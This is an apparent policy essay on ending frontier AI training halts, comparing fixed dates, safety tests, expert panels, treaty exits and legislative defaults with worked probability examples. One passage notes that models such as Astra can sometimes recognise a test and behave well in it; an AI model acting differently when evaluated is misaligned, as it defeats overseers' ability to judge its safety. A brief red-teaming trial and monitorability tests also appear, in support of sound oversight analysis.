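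Tests of whether the conditions have been met can be wrong, and the risk of lifting a halt too soon grows with each review. Suppose that a panel reviews the evidence once a year and always recognises success, but wrongly passes an unsafe state 10% of the time. If the work takes ten years, the panel will meet nine times before the work is finished. The chance of getting all nine decisions right is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, which leaves about a 61% chance of lifting the halt too soon. To keep that risk down to 10%, the panel could wrongly pass an unsafe state only about 1.2% of the time.

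Even so, the flawed panel does better than the three-year date. It resumes training too soon in about 31% of cases, compared with 50% for the date. The panel's rate is that low because half the time the work takes only one year, and the panel judges those cases correctly. When the work takes ten years, the panel's halt lasts 6.5 years on average, more than twice as long as the fixed pause.

Governments can also limit the damage from a single mistake by requiring two passes in a row. In the ten-year case, this cuts the chance of lifting the halt too soon from 61% to about 7%, but it can prolong the halt by up to a year after the work is finished. Scher and colleagues similarly want alignment research to have a record of success over several years. Reviews every three years, the interval in their treaty, would give the panel only three chances to make the mistake.

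| Rule for resuming | If the work takes 1 year | If the work takes 10 years | Chance of resuming too soon, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three-year pause** | 2 years late | 7 years early | 50% |
| **Ten-year pause** | 9 years late | On time | 0% |
| **Perfect yearly test** | On time | On time | 0% |
| **Yearly test, 10% wrong passes** | On time | 61% chance of ending early | 31% |
| **Same test, two passes in a row** | 1 year late | 7% chance of ending early | 4% |
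| **Same test every three years** | 2 years late | 27% chance of ending early | 14% |

The figures assume that the panel's mistakes are independent. But the reviewers might make the same mistake every year, for example because models such as Astra can sometimes recognise a test and behave well in it. If the mistakes were perfectly correlated, the chance of a premature restart in the ten-year case would be 10%, and a second pass would not lower it.

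The example also assumes that the panel never fails a safe state, that safety work goes equally fast under every rule, that nobody cheats or withdraws, and that governments obey the panel. Supporters of fixed terms would object most to the assumption that the three-year date is final, since governments can renew a pause if the work turns out to be slow.

### Can anyone write the conditions down?

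The obvious objection is that the conditions are vague, a complaint Bostrom makes about safety criteria in general. "Broad scientific consensus" and "due caution" can be read in many ways. There is also little precedent to copy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that states particular conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

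Finke distinguishes a condition's accuracy (whether it tracks the actual risk) from its verifiability (whether everyone can tell that it has been met). Conditions that are better on one are usually worse on the other. He rates a fixed date high on verifiability and low on accuracy. He rates progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. He would put accuracy first for governments that fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Governments that fear AI less would have more reason to prefer a fixed date.

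Conditions could be much more specific than those in the 2025 statement. Governments might require a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, which would mean extracting the algorithms from a neural network and verifying them. Many people who build AI consider this intractable. Governments could also require an account of every concept a model uses to reach its answers, but nobody has yet turned research on this into a precise test.

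A third option is to pay people to attack a model and require that none of them succeed. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on individual test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The same system could therefore pass or fail depending on who attacked it and for how long, so governments would have to specify both.

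Finke recommends none of these conditions and thinks none of them would be enough on its own. People could also game a precise condition. AI companies would work hard to meet it, whether or not the result was safe. People who wanted the halt to continue could try to prevent the condition from being met. If it were a period without AI-related incidents, for example, they could cause some. If it required a global AI project with a particular country as a member, that country could hold out for concessions.

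Supporters of a conditional halt can reply that vagueness does less harm under their design than under a fixed term. If nobody can say what "safe" means, a conditional halt keeps training stopped, while a fixed term lets it resume when the term ends. That is a good argument for someone who thinks the danger is great. But whoever interprets the vague words then decides how long the halt lasts, and a company or government that wants to resume will see little difference between a vague condition and a refusal.

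### Experts who may never agree

A council of experts could judge whether the conditions have been met, but somebody would first have to decide what to ask them. Finke considers asking them to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. The halt would continue as long as the experts judged that it made extinction substantially less likely. Governments might still reject the council's verdict because they care more than the experts about unemployment, for instance, or because they are more or less cautious in general. Some might foresee this and refuse to join an agreement that gave a council the final decision.

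Finke expects that a survey of AI experts in the United States and China today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, either about the risks or about how to address them. He thinks that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent and that direct discussion would speed this up. That may be too optimistic if the halt works, because much of the evidence that could settle the argument would come from more capable models, which nobody would be allowed to train.

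In the one-or-ten-year example, the panel always recognised success. If a divided panel instead approved a safe state only 10% of the time, the halt would last nine years longer than necessary on average, and it would never end if the panel never reached agreement.

One reply is that a broad consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, so governments could set the required majority in advance. Another is that serious disagreement about whether a technology will kill everyone is a good reason not to build it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But Bostrom calculates that if only people already alive count, the best launch date can leave a risk of more than 10%. So experts could agree about the size of the risk and still disagree about whether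 to lift the halt, because that decision depends partly on values.

### A halt that outlasts the danger

Barnett feared that even a temporary pause might become permanent, and a conditional halt could do so without repeated extensions. Finke notes that an agreement without stated conditions for relaxing it could continue after the risks had been dealt with. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement that provides for neither termination nor withdrawal normally ends only when all the parties consent, so a single government could keep everyone bound. Conditional bans in other fields have sometimes lasted for decades.

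Supporters also disagree about whether the halt should ever end. Scher and colleagues' plan ends with the safe introduction of superintelligence, but some signatories of the 2025 statement don't seem to want superintelligence at all. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that there is "simply no need" to pursue it, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". They could accept every safety result and still campaign against lifting the prohibition, because public buy-in is a separate condition. Opponents who suspect that "until it is safe" means "never" are probably right about part of the coalition.

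The usual defence of such a halt is that governments can end one that has gone on too long, but nobody can reverse human extinction. This is true, and it may be decisive for anyone who gives weight to future generations, but it does not address Bostrom's point about the people who would die during an unnecessary delay.

### Countries outside the agreement

If the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, according to Scher and colleagues. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next-closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A conditional halt might last much longer, and the parties can't promise one another that it won't, so they need nearly every country to join or a way to stop those that don't.

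A rival may take longer to catch up with a halted leader than the size of the gap suggests. In Gan's illustrative model, the follower needs 12 months to close its six-month gap. This is because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances, and after the leader halts, it has less and less to copy. The result depends heavily on the follower having less compute. With as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Having less to copy slows a rival but doesn't stop it, and the halt may need to last for decades.

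The proposals differ most over what members should do when an outsider gets close. Finke would let them withdraw with four months' notice, because no frontier data centre has yet been built in less than about four months. That would give them time to restart before the outsider overtook them. Scher and colleagues want nobody to restart, so they would have members withhold chips from the outsider and, if that failed, sabotage or destroy its equipment.

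They admit that this may not hold. Leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. If leaders ended the agreement, the halt would be over because a rival was close, with the safety conditions still unmet.

### The 2023 argument for waiting

The best-known argument for a "conditional pause" in the 2023 forum debate is about when a pause should start, although people sometimes cite the debate in support of conditional halts. One participant compared an immediate ban on models more powerful than GPT-4 with a rule that would stop developers only when a model reaches a dangerous capability, much like the checkpoints Rodriguez describes. The trigger might be that a model can complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself without human help. Development could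 resume once there was enough evidence that the danger would not arise.

That last requirement is a condition for ending the pause, but the argument for the proposal was mainly about the advantages of waiting. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to study when the pause began. Stronger evidence of danger would make people more willing to pause, so the pause might last longer. The rule would also attract wider support, because nobody would have to stop anything they were already doing. The participant conceded that an immediate ban would be simpler to explain and harder to game.

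A fixed-length pause would have all of these advantages too, since a government could wait for the same trigger and then stop training for exactly two years. The 2023 argument is for starting late, so it does not support a halt like the one in the draft treaty, which would start early.

Scher and colleagues would stop training as soon as governments could agree to do so, rather than wait for a model to reach the trigger. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as any further training. Waiting would also let AI chips spread more widely and give states time to build secret facilities.

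## The case for combining a date with conditions

A pause with a fixed end date can expire while models are still dangerous, and a halt that depends on a test can continue long after the danger is over. An agreement with both a date and a test might limit each problem, provided its drafters say what happens if the date arrives before the test is met, or the reverse.

In a July 2026 workshop paper, Finke works through the options for a case in which NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the compute anyone may use for a training run, while some countries with weaker AI industries stay outside. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. The parties would raise the cap in steps as conditions improved, and a high enough cap would in effect end the agreement.

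Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same compute, so the parties might have to tighten the cap while still discussing when to relax it.

### How Finke grades seven endings

Finke judges each way of ending the limits by its accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty, and precedent. Sovereignty is preserved if a government has a plausible way out when it changes its mind about AI. A government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat, and Finke expects governments to change their minds faster about AI than about other policy areas. Precedent is whether earlier agreements have used such a condition successfully.

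| Way of ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No ending condition** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| **Fixed time limit** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Withdrawal after extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **A global AI project exists** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
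| **Progress in preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Parties write the conditions later** | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. That bill would belong in the first row. The grades are Finke's own judgements and are not entirely consistent. His table rates the precedent for having no ending condition as medium, but his text calls it low.

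For governments that take the danger very seriously, Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

That ranking can change which design comes first. Finke doesn't add up the grades, but suppose low is worth one point, medium two and high three. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points and progress in preparedness gets 8. If the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness comes first with 23 points and the time limit gets 19. Two governments that agree on every grade could therefore still want different designs because they rank the criteria differently.

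Combining a date with conditions is also attractive because, by Finke's grades, a time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, while preparedness is the only condition that rates highly for accuracy.

### A deadline for writing the test

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree on any after five years, they could jointly extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A country could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

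Finke takes the idea of two stages from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members were not sure enough to commit to particular limits, so they committed to research first. Finke would impose the limits immediately, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did, and leave only the decision about how they end for later. After a few years under the cap, governments would know how it had affected safety research and could write better conditions.

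The five-year date is therefore a deadline for agreeing on conditions, not for meeting them. If the parties agreed in the fifth year, the cap would presumably stay until those conditions were met.

Finke doesn't say what happens if the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. His statement that the agreement "should end after 5 years" suggests it would lapse. But he also presents extension and termination as alternatives the parties may choose between, so a lawyer could argue that the cap continues until they choose one.

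If the cap lapses, Finke's design is a fixed-term limit with an option to extend. A country that wants to resume training only has to reject every proposal until the five years are over. More cautious countries would know this and might accept weak conditions to avoid losing the cap altogether.

If the cap continues by default, the design is a conditional halt, and the real condition is that governments reach an agreement. A cautious country can then reject every proposal, leaving the others to accept its strict conditions or keep waiting. Even if the same organisation proposed the same conditions in both cases, whether the cap continued or expired by default would decide which side had to give way.

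This weakens Finke's argument that the parties should approve the conditions because their approval would rule out any that are too lax or too strict. A right to refuse protects a government only from terms it considers worse than having no deal. Cautious governments therefore gain little by refusing lax conditions if the cap lapses without a deal, and governments eager to resume gain little by refusing strict ones if the cap continues.

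A failure to agree is quite likely. NATO has 32 members, so with China, 33 governments would have to agree. If each had a 95% chance of accepting a set of conditions, independently of the others, the chance that all 33 would accept is only 18%. Allies influence one another, so the real chance should be higher. Finke also suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide. If only the United States and China decided, the chance of agreement would be 90% under the same assumption.

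The withdrawal clause also lets an unhappy government leave with four months' notice. That is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. He would omit the clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The default would then matter even more, because no government could avoid it by withdrawing.

### What each mixed form does to the risk

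Drafters could set a minimum term followed by a test, or a test with a latest end date. They could also set a date on which the halt renews automatically unless someone objects.

In the earlier example, safety work takes one year or ten, and a yearly panel wrongly passes an unsafe state 10% of the time. For the self-renewing date, suppose that two powers decide every three years whether to renew. Each has a 10% chance of objecting while the danger remains, and at least one always objects once the danger is over.

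| Rule for resuming | If the work takes 1 year | If the work takes 10 years | Chance of resuming too soon, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly test alone** | On time | 61% chance of ending early | 31% |
| **Three-year minimum, then yearly test** | 2 years late | 52% chance of ending early | 26% |
| **Yearly test, ending by year five at the latest** | On time | Always ends early | 50% |
| **Three-year term, renewed unless one of two powers objects** | 2 years late | 47% chance of ending early | 23% |

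A minimum term helps only a little here because it removes two of the panel's nine chances to make a mistake. The latest date looks worst in the table, which covers only a panel that always approves a safe state. With the divided panel, which approves a safe state only 10% of the time, a latest date in year five cuts the average overrun from nine years to 3.1 when the work takes one year. People who mainly fear a permanent halt therefore have good reason to want a latest date, but those more worried about a premature restart should avoid one.

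### A minimum term followed by a test

Anthropic's current delay combines a date with a condition. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that small-scale research and development continues inside the company during the delay.

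A minimum term lets a company plan safety work without worrying that the pause will end next week. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to such work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay had helped with both, although nobody can tell from those totals how much would have happened anyway.

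The weak point comes in January, when Anthropic will judge its own progress. Being "satisfied" is as subjective as OpenAI being "confident" in September. Amodei also presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Each extension would also do more competitive harm than the last. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead over Chinese models. A second or third extension could use up most of a company's lead over its American rivals, so the company would face growing pressure to be satisfied that the conditions had been met.

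Amodei (2026) wants the law to impose a different kind of wait on every frontier company. The law he outlines would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in each company, and would slow the use of AI to build more AI. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he again rejects a pause, though he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely.

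The wait would last about 60 to 90 days after a company trained a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to examine each model. Mynavi News reports that the responsible agency could extend the wait.

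This part of the plan would pause one use of a model and leave training legal. On its own, it is a fixed-term pause with a possible extension, because the pause ends if the agency does nothing. Under another part of the plan, an agency could block models that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Combining the two comes closer to a minimum term followed by a test.

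Even then, the agency would have to act to stop the company. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, an earlier essay by Amodei described checkpoints like Rodriguez's, which put the burden of showing safety on the developer. Legislators adopting his ideas would need to choose between those two defaults.

The conditions would need to include a test that a company could fail. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major companies already test their models before release, but that this doesn't mean the tests constrain them. He thinks companies could satisfy risk-report requirements without taking them seriously. He also wants Dario Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties, since the fear that authoritarian states would get ahead applies mainly to a pause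 that leaves those states out.

### How long the minimum should be

Anthropic is already trying a shorter version of the legal wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei says the period could get longer.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He compares it to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He assumes six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, between the start of recursive self-improvement and the level of capability that concerns him. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total only 84 days.

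The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait. Under one of its proposals, companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

| Wait after training | Most generations possible in a year | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days, Anthropic's experiment** | 26 | 84 days |
| **60–90 days, Amodei's proposed law** | 4–6 | 12–18 months |
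| **9 months, AI Futures proposal** | 1.3 | 4.5 years |

These figures are based on the assumption that each generation of models must help build the next. Companies could keep using older ones during the wait, so the actual delay would be shorter.

A wait of a fixed number of days slows development proportionally more as AI shortens the time needed to build each generation. If a generation takes six months to build, a 90-day wait makes each cycle about 50% longer. If AI cuts that time to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. This may already matter at Anthropic. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

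The AI Futures Project argues for the rule on political grounds, saying that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should have little objection because the rule would hardly affect the slow progress they expect. But auditors would have to decide when a model's activity counted as AI research. An exemption for safety work would make that harder because the same experiment can improve both safety and capabilities.

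### A test with a latest date

None of the plans from OpenAI, Anthropic or the AI Futures Project clearly combines a date with conditions, but two of them include a test to which governments could add a deadline.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first test would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can monitor what a model is doing. Finke had encouraged companies to develop requirements like these into conditions that an international agreement could use.

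This amounts to a series of conditional halts. OpenAI sets no dates or numerical thresholds and names no enforcer. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Business Standard points out that there is no agreed measure yet of how far AI may exceed human abilities before restrictions apply.

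OpenAI's preferred measure, alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A score of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores are better, so raising a limit on intelligence would mean lowering the minimum perplexity allowed.

A model's perplexity score depends on which text it must predict and how it divides that text into pieces, so companies would need a common method. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a regulator that relied on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that most concern it.

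The AI Futures Project's stopgap pause would last until the government had measures in place for training to resume. This condition depends on the government's readiness, and no model has to pass a test. The project warns that companies might generate training data in advance, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

The nine-month rule is one possible replacement for that pause. Another would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Publication makes the rule easier to enforce, because a company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would give its competitors the results.

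The project would prefer a limit on risk, if governments could run one well. Outside assessors might require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. Companies would have to meet this condition continuously, not just once to end a pause. If three companies each stayed at 1%, their combined risk would reach about 40% after 17 months. The project offers 1% as an example and admits that this is enormously high by the standards of other industries.

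If a government adopted the temporary pause but set it to end after 12 months at the latest, officials would have a strong reason to finish the new rules, and companies would know the longest they might have to wait. But companies that disliked the new rules could delay them until then and resume with neither the pause nor the new rules in force. To avoid rewarding delay, the government could make the 70% rule take effect automatically when the 12 months end.

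The pause in the *AI 2040: Plan A* scenario has a start year and an end year, but those years don't show whether a deadline or a safety finding would end it.

### A date that renews itself

Finke's plan could take this form if its two-year extension began automatically unless a party objected. The halt would then not lapse just because a government was busy or deadlocked. Each government would also know when it could next leave openly, so it would have less reason to cheat before then.

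However, a single objection would end the halt. If each of 33 governments had an independent 2% chance of objecting at each renewal, the halt would have a 51% chance of surviving one renewal and only a 14% chance of surviving three in a row. A government could also threaten to object for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to win a trade concession.

Drafters could require several objections to end the halt, or let one objection trigger a vote. If they chose a vote, they would still have to decide whether training resumes if no side wins a majority.

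## Who must act when the end date arrives

A legislature has to pass a new law to continue a fixed-term pause past its end date, but it can keep a pause with no end date by doing nothing. In *Temporary Legislation*, the legal scholar Gersen (2007) argues that this default is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws, but that it matters a great deal because passing any law is so hard. He thinks blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law.

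American politicians were already arguing in the 1780s about whether laws should expire unless renewed. James Madison told the Constitutional Convention that in doubtful cases legislators would probably limit how long laws lasted, "so as to require renewal instead of repeal". In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry wanted an end date in a law on import duties because, without one, the president or a single house could block its repeal. The difficulty of repeal that Gerry objected to is also why an open-ended halt appeals to people who fear AI.

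### Three bodies that must all agree

Suppose a House, a Senate and a president must all consent to any change in the law, and each independently favours the pause with probability 0.6. If the pause expires unless they renew it, it continues only if all three favour it, which has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%. If it continues unless they repeal it, it ends only if all three oppose it, so the probability that it continues is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

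The difference of 72 percentage points equals the chance that the three bodies disagree, because when they agree they can pass whatever they want, regardless of the default. If each body favours the pause with probability p, the difference is 3p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 1/2.

| Chance that each body favours the pause | Survives if it needs renewal | Survives unless repealed | Chance that the bodies disagree |
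|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 3% | 66% | 63% |
| **60%** | 22% | 94% | 72% |
| **90%** | 73% | 99.9% | 27% |

The top row is a problem for supporters of open-ended halts, because a halt that each body probably opposes still has a 66% chance of surviving. Supporters of end dates often assume that legislators will renew a popular pause, but the bottom row casts doubt on that assumption.

The political scientist George Tsebelis, who developed the theory of veto players, expects change to become harder as more bodies must agree to it and their views move apart. A fourth independent body would cut a fixed-term pause's chance of renewal to 13% and raise the chance that a pause without an end date survives to 97%. But a body whose views always lie between those of the others would make no difference, because it would never block a change that the others all wanted.

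Real politicians belong to the same parties and react to the same events, so their decisions are not independent. If the three bodies always agreed, the pause would have a 60% chance of surviving under either default. If they decided as one half the time and independently the rest, the chance would be 41% if the pause needed renewal and 77% if it had no end date.

The filibuster widens the gap. In the US Senate, a minority can usually block a bill, whether a renewal or a repeal, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that 60 senators support the pause, a 10% chance that 60 want to end it, and a 60% chance that neither side has 60. Renewal then succeeds 11% of the time, while a pause with no end date survives 98% of the time.

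The basic example already includes the possibility of a presidential veto, because the president is one of the three bodies. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If it did so in one out of ten cases where both chambers agreed and the president objected, the figures would change only slightly, to 23% and 93%.

### Passing the pause in the first place

These figures apply once the pause is law, but the default also affects whether it becomes law. Suppose a pause costs an AI company the same amount, v, every year, and the company gives each year's loss 90% of the weight of the previous year's. A three-year pause costs it v + 0.9v + 0.81v, or 2.71v. A permanent pause costs it v/(1 − 0.9), or 10v, so the company would spend almost four times as much to stop the permanent one.

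Gersen uses the same calculation to explain why temporary laws should be worth less to interest groups. In practice the difference is smaller, because companies know that legislators might renew a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. He also expects groups to treat a ten-year law, in its early years, much like a permanent one, so a ten-year pause might face almost as much opposition as a permanent one.

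Politicians have a similar reason to prefer an end date. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) draws on earlier work by Dziuda and Loeper, who found that the legislator with the deciding vote on introducing a measure may not have the deciding vote on repealing it. Anyone who expects to lose that influence will be less willing to introduce the measure. For example, a president might accept a two-year pause but reject an open-ended one because a hostile House could block its repeal.

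A dated pause would have to be far more likely to become law to make up for the risk that it won't be renewed. In the three-body example, a pause with no end date is 4.3 times as likely to survive as a dated one. If the pause with no end date had a 20% chance of becoming law, the dated version would need an 87% chance to have the same odds of being in force after the first term. But someone who mainly wants training to stop for the next two years should choose whichever version is more likely to pass.

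### What the bodies get if they refuse

The three-body example simplifies by treating each body as either for or against the pause. Legislators actually compare a renewal bill with what will happen if it fails. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal therefore depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply if the temporary one expired. A senator who dislikes an AI pause might still vote to renew it if the alternative were no limits on training.

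Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed how this affects bargaining. In their model, an official proposes a budget, such as one for local schools, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law sets a fall-back budget that the official does not control. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, called this fall-back the reversion point. The worse it is for the voters, the larger the budget they will accept to avoid it.

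The same reasoning applies to limits on AI. Suppose limits range from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete halt), and the legislator with the deciding vote wants 4 and prefers whichever option is closer to it. A safety agency that wants the strictest possible rules drafts the renewal bill, and nobody can amend it. If expiry would bring the limits down to 0, the agency can get 8, because 8 is no further from 4 than 0 is. If expiry would leave the limits at 3, the agency can get only 5. An end date that would leave no limits in place can help supporters of a strict pause, provided they write the bill.

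An open-ended halt can help its opponents in the same way. If the law stays at 10 until someone changes it, and allies of the AI companies draft the bill, the legislator will accept 0, because 0 is four steps from what the legislator wants and the halt is six. The other veto players could still refuse, but a very strict default gives moderates a reason to accept a very weak replacement.

Romer and Rosenthal raised this problem about a 1976 Senate bill that would have required Congress to reauthorise federal programmes at least every five years. The bill was meant to eliminate wasteful spending, but if committees were unwilling to let a programme's funding fall to zero, the agency running it could demand a larger budget. For important programmes, Romer and Rosenthal preferred a fall-back above zero. An AI pause could likewise be followed by a moderate ceiling on training compute instead of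 no rules at all. Whoever drafts the renewal would then have less bargaining power.

Their model probably overstates the drafter's power in a legislature. In the model, there is only one vote, everyone's preferences are known, and voters cannot propose alternatives. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that legislators have more opportunities to form coalitions and introduce alternatives. If members could freely amend the AI bill, the result would be closer to 4.

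### When today's limit is tomorrow's default

In an open-ended system, each agreement also sets the starting point for the next negotiation. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) models two parties that must agree on public spending in each period, after one of them, chosen at random, makes a proposal. If they do not agree, spending falls to zero under one rule and continues at the previous level under the other.

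Neither rule works well when circumstances change. If spending lapses, the result depends on which party happens to make the next proposal. If it continues, the parties can be stuck with an outdated spending level.

On the same scale of AI limits, suppose one party wants 5, the other wants 9, and they settle on 6. Safety research then goes well, and their preferences fall to 3 and 7. If the limit continues by default, it stays at 6, because the first party wants to lower it and the second refuses. If it lapses to 0, the first party can get 3 when it makes the proposal, and the second can get 6 when it does. So a limit that continues by default doesn't change with the progress in safety, while one that lapses can end up depending on who holds office.

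Bowen and colleagues find that well-chosen expiry dates can solve the problem when the changes are predictable. When the changes are unpredictable, the parties can agree on a rule that adjusts spending to circumstances. In the model, whoever proposes first chooses an efficient rule of this kind, and the rule lasts because each party would reject any change that benefits the other. American unemployment insurance works somewhat like this, offering extra weeks of benefits when unemployment is high.

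This is a good argument for a conditional halt, but it assumes both parties can see when circumstances have changed. Nobody publishes an agreed measure of whether it is safe to resume training, the way governments publish unemployment figures. If the parties have to bargain over whether the condition holds, they can end up in the same deadlock as before.

### Two states that can each leave

Removing the end date may achieve much less in a treaty between states than in a domestic law. Suppose the United States and China each want to stay in a pause with probability 0.8, independently. If the treaty expires unless both renew it, it survives with probability 0.8², or 64%. The probability is the same if the treaty has no end date but either country can leave without penalty, because either government can then end it alone. Ending an open-ended domestic law takes the consent of all three bodies.

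If governments always act on their wishes, the open-ended treaty is more likely to survive only if leaving is more burdensome than declining to renew. If that burden raised each government's chance of staying to 95%, the treaty would have a 90% chance of surviving. A government that leaves may have to give public reasons and then wait through a notice period while its rival prepares. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it would also have to give up its large AI chip clusters. A government that lets a treaty expire can usually avoid all of this.

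A crisis or a deadlock at home can also keep a government from acting. If each government had a 10% chance of doing nothing, regardless of what it wanted, renewal would succeed 52% of the time, and an open-ended treaty with free exit would survive 67% of the time. A treaty that renews automatically unless someone objects would have the same advantage.

Domestic rules can matter even more. Suppose China still wants to stay with probability 0.8, but the decision in America involves the three bodies from the earlier example.

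| Rule in the United States | Chance that the treaty survives |
|---|---|
| **All three bodies must approve renewal** | 17% |
| **No end date, and the president can withdraw alone** | 48% |
| **No end date, and all three must approve withdrawal** | 75% |

A treaty without an end date could therefore still be fragile if one official can take the country out of it.

Making a treaty harder to leave can also discourage governments from joining. Suppose a treaty that was easy to leave had a 50% chance of attracting both signatures and a 64% chance of surviving once signed. A version that was harder to leave, with a 90% chance of surviving, would need more than a 35% chance of attracting both signatures to be more likely to produce a lasting treaty. Gersen cites a model by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos in which uncertainty can lead states to negotiate in stages. A government that does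 not yet know how dangerous AI will become might sign a first stage even if it would refuse a permanent commitment.

### Agreeing that the test has been met

A conditional halt works much like a law with no end date, because it continues if the people judging whether its safety conditions are met cannot agree. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president must all accept that the conditions are met, and each would do so independently with probability 0.4. The chance that they lift the halt is 0.4³, or about 6%, so it survives about 94% of the time, the same as the pause that needed repeal.

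In Scher and colleagues' treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to end the halt. If each independently had an 80% chance of being satisfied, both would be satisfied only 64% of the time, and the halt would otherwise continue. But if either could leave the treaty without penalty, a government that failed to persuade the other could resume training anyway.

A clear test can reduce the deadlock by producing evidence that all three bodies interpret the same way. They would then agree more often, and if they always agreed, the chance of lifting the halt would rise from 6% to 40%.

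Legislators could also make the halt hard to end until an expert agency certifies that the conditions hold, and then reverse the default. The halt would end 60 days after certification unless the House, the Senate and the president enacted a law to keep it. If each independently still favoured the halt with probability 0.6, it would survive only 22% of the time after certification.

### Is the burden of renewal useful?

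Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would make Congress vote again in front of its constituents and give the opposition a regular opportunity to warn the public. Gersen takes this argument seriously but points out that Hamilton never explained why a later Congress would fail to repeal a plainly harmful law. A temporary law might get less scrutiny because legislators expect to revisit it.

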